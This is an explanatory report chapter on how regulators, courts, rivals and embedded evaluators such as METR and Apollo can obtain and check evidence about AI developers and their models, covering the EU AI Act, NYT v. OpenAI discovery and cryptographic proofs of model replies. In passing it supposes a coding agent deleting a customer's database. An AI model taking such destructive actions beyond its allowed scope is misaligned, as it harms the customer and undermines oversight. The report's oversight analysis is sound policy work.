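Nearly every method described so far needs something that only the developer can supply, such as a log, a checkpoint or a proof. A developer with no obligation to supply it can refuse. Regulators can threaten fines and litigants can ask a judge for an order, but a rival can usually use only what the developer publishes or agrees to show.

### What European regulators can demand

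The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, education and credit assessment. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed many of the high-risk rules. This is the position in December 2026:

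| Duty or power | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recording events automatically and keeping the logs | High-risk systems | Starts on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| Keeping technical documents, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content | General-purpose models | In force, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
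| Assessing and reducing serious risks | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force |
| The European Commission's powers to demand documents, examine a model, order changes and impose fines | General-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The logging duties are in Chapter III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed the first three sections of that chapter. Once the duties apply, a high-risk system will have to record events throughout its life, and the developer and the organisation using the system will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require signatures or copies held by outsiders, so a log file that the developer can edit may comply. The duties are also unlikely to help a customer whose database was deleted by a coding agent, because such agents don't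 normally count as high-risk.

The powers over general-purpose models are much stronger. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, the Commission can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention weights here, so a developer might contest a demand for them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale.

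The maximum fine, which also applies to misleading answers, is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If the Commission had a 5% chance of detecting a false answer, the expected fine would be up to €30 million, enough to outweigh any smaller gain from lying, by the same reasoning as for a covert adversary. A developer hiding grounds for a billion-euro lawsuit might still lie.

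The chance of detection depends partly on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which it may need because a regulator has to know that something happened before it can ask for the records. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

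### A threshold that developers measure themselves

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for an ordinary language model is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, well over the threshold. Open-1B comes to only 3.9 × 10²¹.

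Anyone can do this calculation for Llama or Open-1B because their developers published both numbers. For a closed model, the developer does the calculation and has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers choose their method if they expect the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ and stay within the permitted error. The Commission can demand the underlying records, and it can designate a model as having systemic risk without a notification, but somebody first has to suspect that the figure is wrong.

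The threshold also doesn't count computing power used after training. In Ansari's example, a model that answers in one pass would need 10²⁶ operations of training to gain an ability, while a model that reasons for longer or generates many answers and picks one might gain it with 10²⁴. An accurate report of the second model's training would put it far below the threshold.

### American state laws and assessment bills

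In 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order that had required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to let outsiders check what they report.

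Several proposals would add such a check. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the main kinds. Some would require independent audits of particular uses of AI. Others would license private organisations to certify models, set up a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outsiders inside companies. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers with a private certificate a defence against some lawsuits over harm.

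That reward makes the certificate's scope especially important. CDT points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. To solve the METR problem, a certificate would also have to identify the certified weights, and customers would have to be able to tell that their replies came from those weights.

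### Authenticating a record in an American court

A litigant who obtains a log still has to get it admitted as evidence. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it says it is. This standard is low, and the jury can still decide that the item is false. A witness who recognises the record may be enough. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can instead describe the process or system that made the record and show that it produces an accurate result.

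Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, such as a server log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The official note to that rule describes the usual method of verifying a copy, comparing its hash with the original's. The opponent must get advance notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

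Suppose a developer's log contains the line "agent read customer table, 14:02", and the customer's expert copies the log and certifies that the hashes match. The court then knows that the copy is faithful, but the agent may still have deleted the table. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could explain how the logging system works, but an employee of the developer is often the person best qualified to sign it. To show that the line was false when it was recorded, the customer would need other evidence, such as the database's own records.

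*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. A log can be authentic, in that it came from the developer's server, but still be unreliable because the server recorded the wrong thing. An October 2025 memo to the committee that drafts the rules warned that abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records.

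#### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

The same committee proposed Rule 707 to deal with reliability directly. Under the text Law360 quotes, a party offering a machine's output without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet it. The output would have to help the court, rest on sufficient data, come from a reliable method and reflect a reliable use of that method. Basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

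The proposed rule is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Williams (2026) reports that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study in June 2026, and that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant, and that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026.

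For now, a litigant with a membership inference score will almost certainly need an expert to explain it, and the expert will have to address the unknown rate of false accusations. Rule 707 would have stopped the litigant from avoiding that issue by submitting the score without an expert. It is less clear how the rule would treat the output of a program that checks a cryptographic proof. The program does the same fixed arithmetic each time, but few judges would consider it a basic scientific instrument.

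### What the publishers saw in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Other publishers joined the dispute. The publishers' lawyers needed evidence both that OpenAI had trained on the articles and that ChatGPT reproduced them.

#### The training data

The publishers' lawyers and experts searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up and controlled, under a court order that kept the material confidential. The publishers could choose what to search for, but OpenAI didn't give them a copy of the data.

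In November 2024, the publishers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data since the start of the month, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased their programs and results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not its folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested, and denied that any files were lost.

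The publishers asked the court to make OpenAI search for the articles itself, arguing that the company knew its own data best. That would have saved the publishers a lot of work, but they would have had to trust OpenAI whenever it reported finding nothing.

A search is also limited to data that still exist. In a related lawsuit by book authors, OpenAI disclosed that it had deleted two collections of books in 2022. The authors believed the books came from a pirate library and sought the company's internal messages about the deletion. With the collections gone, those messages were the next best evidence.

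#### The chat logs

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September.

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, and the publishers accepted. OpenAI was to remove names and other identifying details before handing over the conversations.

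In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to the case and that users' privacy was at stake. The publishers wanted the whole sample so that they could measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and test OpenAI's defences. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges considered that removing identifying details, together with the confidentiality order restricting who could read the logs, sufficiently protected users' privacy.

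A random sample of 20 million conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of behaviour that occurs once in every 6.7 million. But OpenAI drew the sample, so the publishers had to trust the company to choose at random. The sample also came only from the logs that OpenAI still had. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete their chats, the sample would understate how often that happened.

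Removing identifying details also means that the version the lawyers read wouldn't match a hash of the original conversation. Someone would have to compare the two versions in confidence, or the court would have to trust OpenAI's account of what it had removed.

### What a rival can obtain

A rival company can sue, but only if it has a legal claim, and a judge will be wary of letting a competitor read trade secrets. A rival state has no such court, and no treaty currently gives one state the right to inspect another's AI developers. Both can examine published weights, check public logs, and buy access to a service to send it prompts. If a developer publishes a commitment to its weights and offers proofs for its replies, rivals can also check those. For anything else, they need the developer's consent.

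Friendly governments can face the same limit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A state that regards the company as a strategic threat has little reason to expect more cooperation.

### Trusting insiders instead

In autumn 2026 the main alternative to evidence that outsiders can check was to let a few trusted people inside the company and rely on their report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

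| Assessor | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Extensive internal data, including a private version of the company's risk report | Its main conclusions, whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
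| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | A report after OpenAI has requested redactions, with no results about models used only inside the company |

The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and that Transluce takes no payment. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

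#### The case for embedded assessors

Insiders can answer questions that can't be stated formally enough for any proof system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had to weigh evidence that often had several plausible interpretations. A proof could confirm that Anthropic had trained a certain model, but it couldn't establish how much AI had sped up the research behind it.

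Insiders can also compare a company's public reports with its internal ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have discovered the difference in tone.

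Developers also have a reasonable case for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so without redaction, there may realistically be no report. Redaction doesn't always remove much that matters. After examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was missing nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

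#### The case against

In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely. METR listed the important items it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

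A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. If Anthropic agrees, the committee's members will be able to check METR's reasoning, but everyone else will have to trust the committee as well.

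Critics also doubt that embedded assessors can stay independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicts that auditors who share an office and go for drinks with the staff will find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, expects redaction to be a political and commercial decision. Anthropic's chief executive has promised not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders can't check that promise because they don't see what the company removed.

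Access at OpenAI is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantial. This would discourage employees from reporting something in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible and welcomes the programme, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

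METR's report still has some value despite these objections. It includes conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, and Anthropic says it broadly agrees with them. A regulator could sensibly use the report to decide which records to demand. A rival government that suspects METR of sympathy for an American company has much less reason to accept the report, and the published version contains nothing that would change its mind.

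### Relying on a proof that a judge can't read

Anyone can check a cryptographic proof, but hardly any judge or official can follow why the check works. Courts already accept DNA tests from people who could not repeat the chemistry, so this need not stop them from accepting a proof, but a judge would need answers to some fairly ordinary questions.

The judge would first need the claim in plain language, such as "This reply came from the weights that the developer committed to on June 3, given this exact prompt," rather than "The proof is valid." That claim can settle a dispute if somebody can also show that METR tested those weights, or that the customer was paying for them. This second part depends on witnesses and documents, and a lawyer can attack it without knowing any cryptography.

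The judge would also need a reason to trust the checking program. American courts usually ask whether experts have tested a method, whether others have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether specialists accept it. FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving replies, does well on error rates because of its soundness theorem. But it is new, and independent specialists have had little time to look for mistakes the theorem doesn't cover.

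Both sides can repeat the check, because each party's expert can run FlashProve's verifier on their own computer. This is an unusual advantage, because a DNA sample may run out, and the publishers' search results vanished from a machine that OpenAI controlled. A judge who doubts both experts can appoint another under Rule 706, and the European Commission can bring in independent experts. The proof, the commitment and the exact version of the verifier would need to be kept, since an appeal may take place years later.

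A failed check needs just as much explanation, because a mismatch doesn't prove intent to deceive. An expert would have to tell the official which innocent causes the evidence rules out before any fine was imposed.
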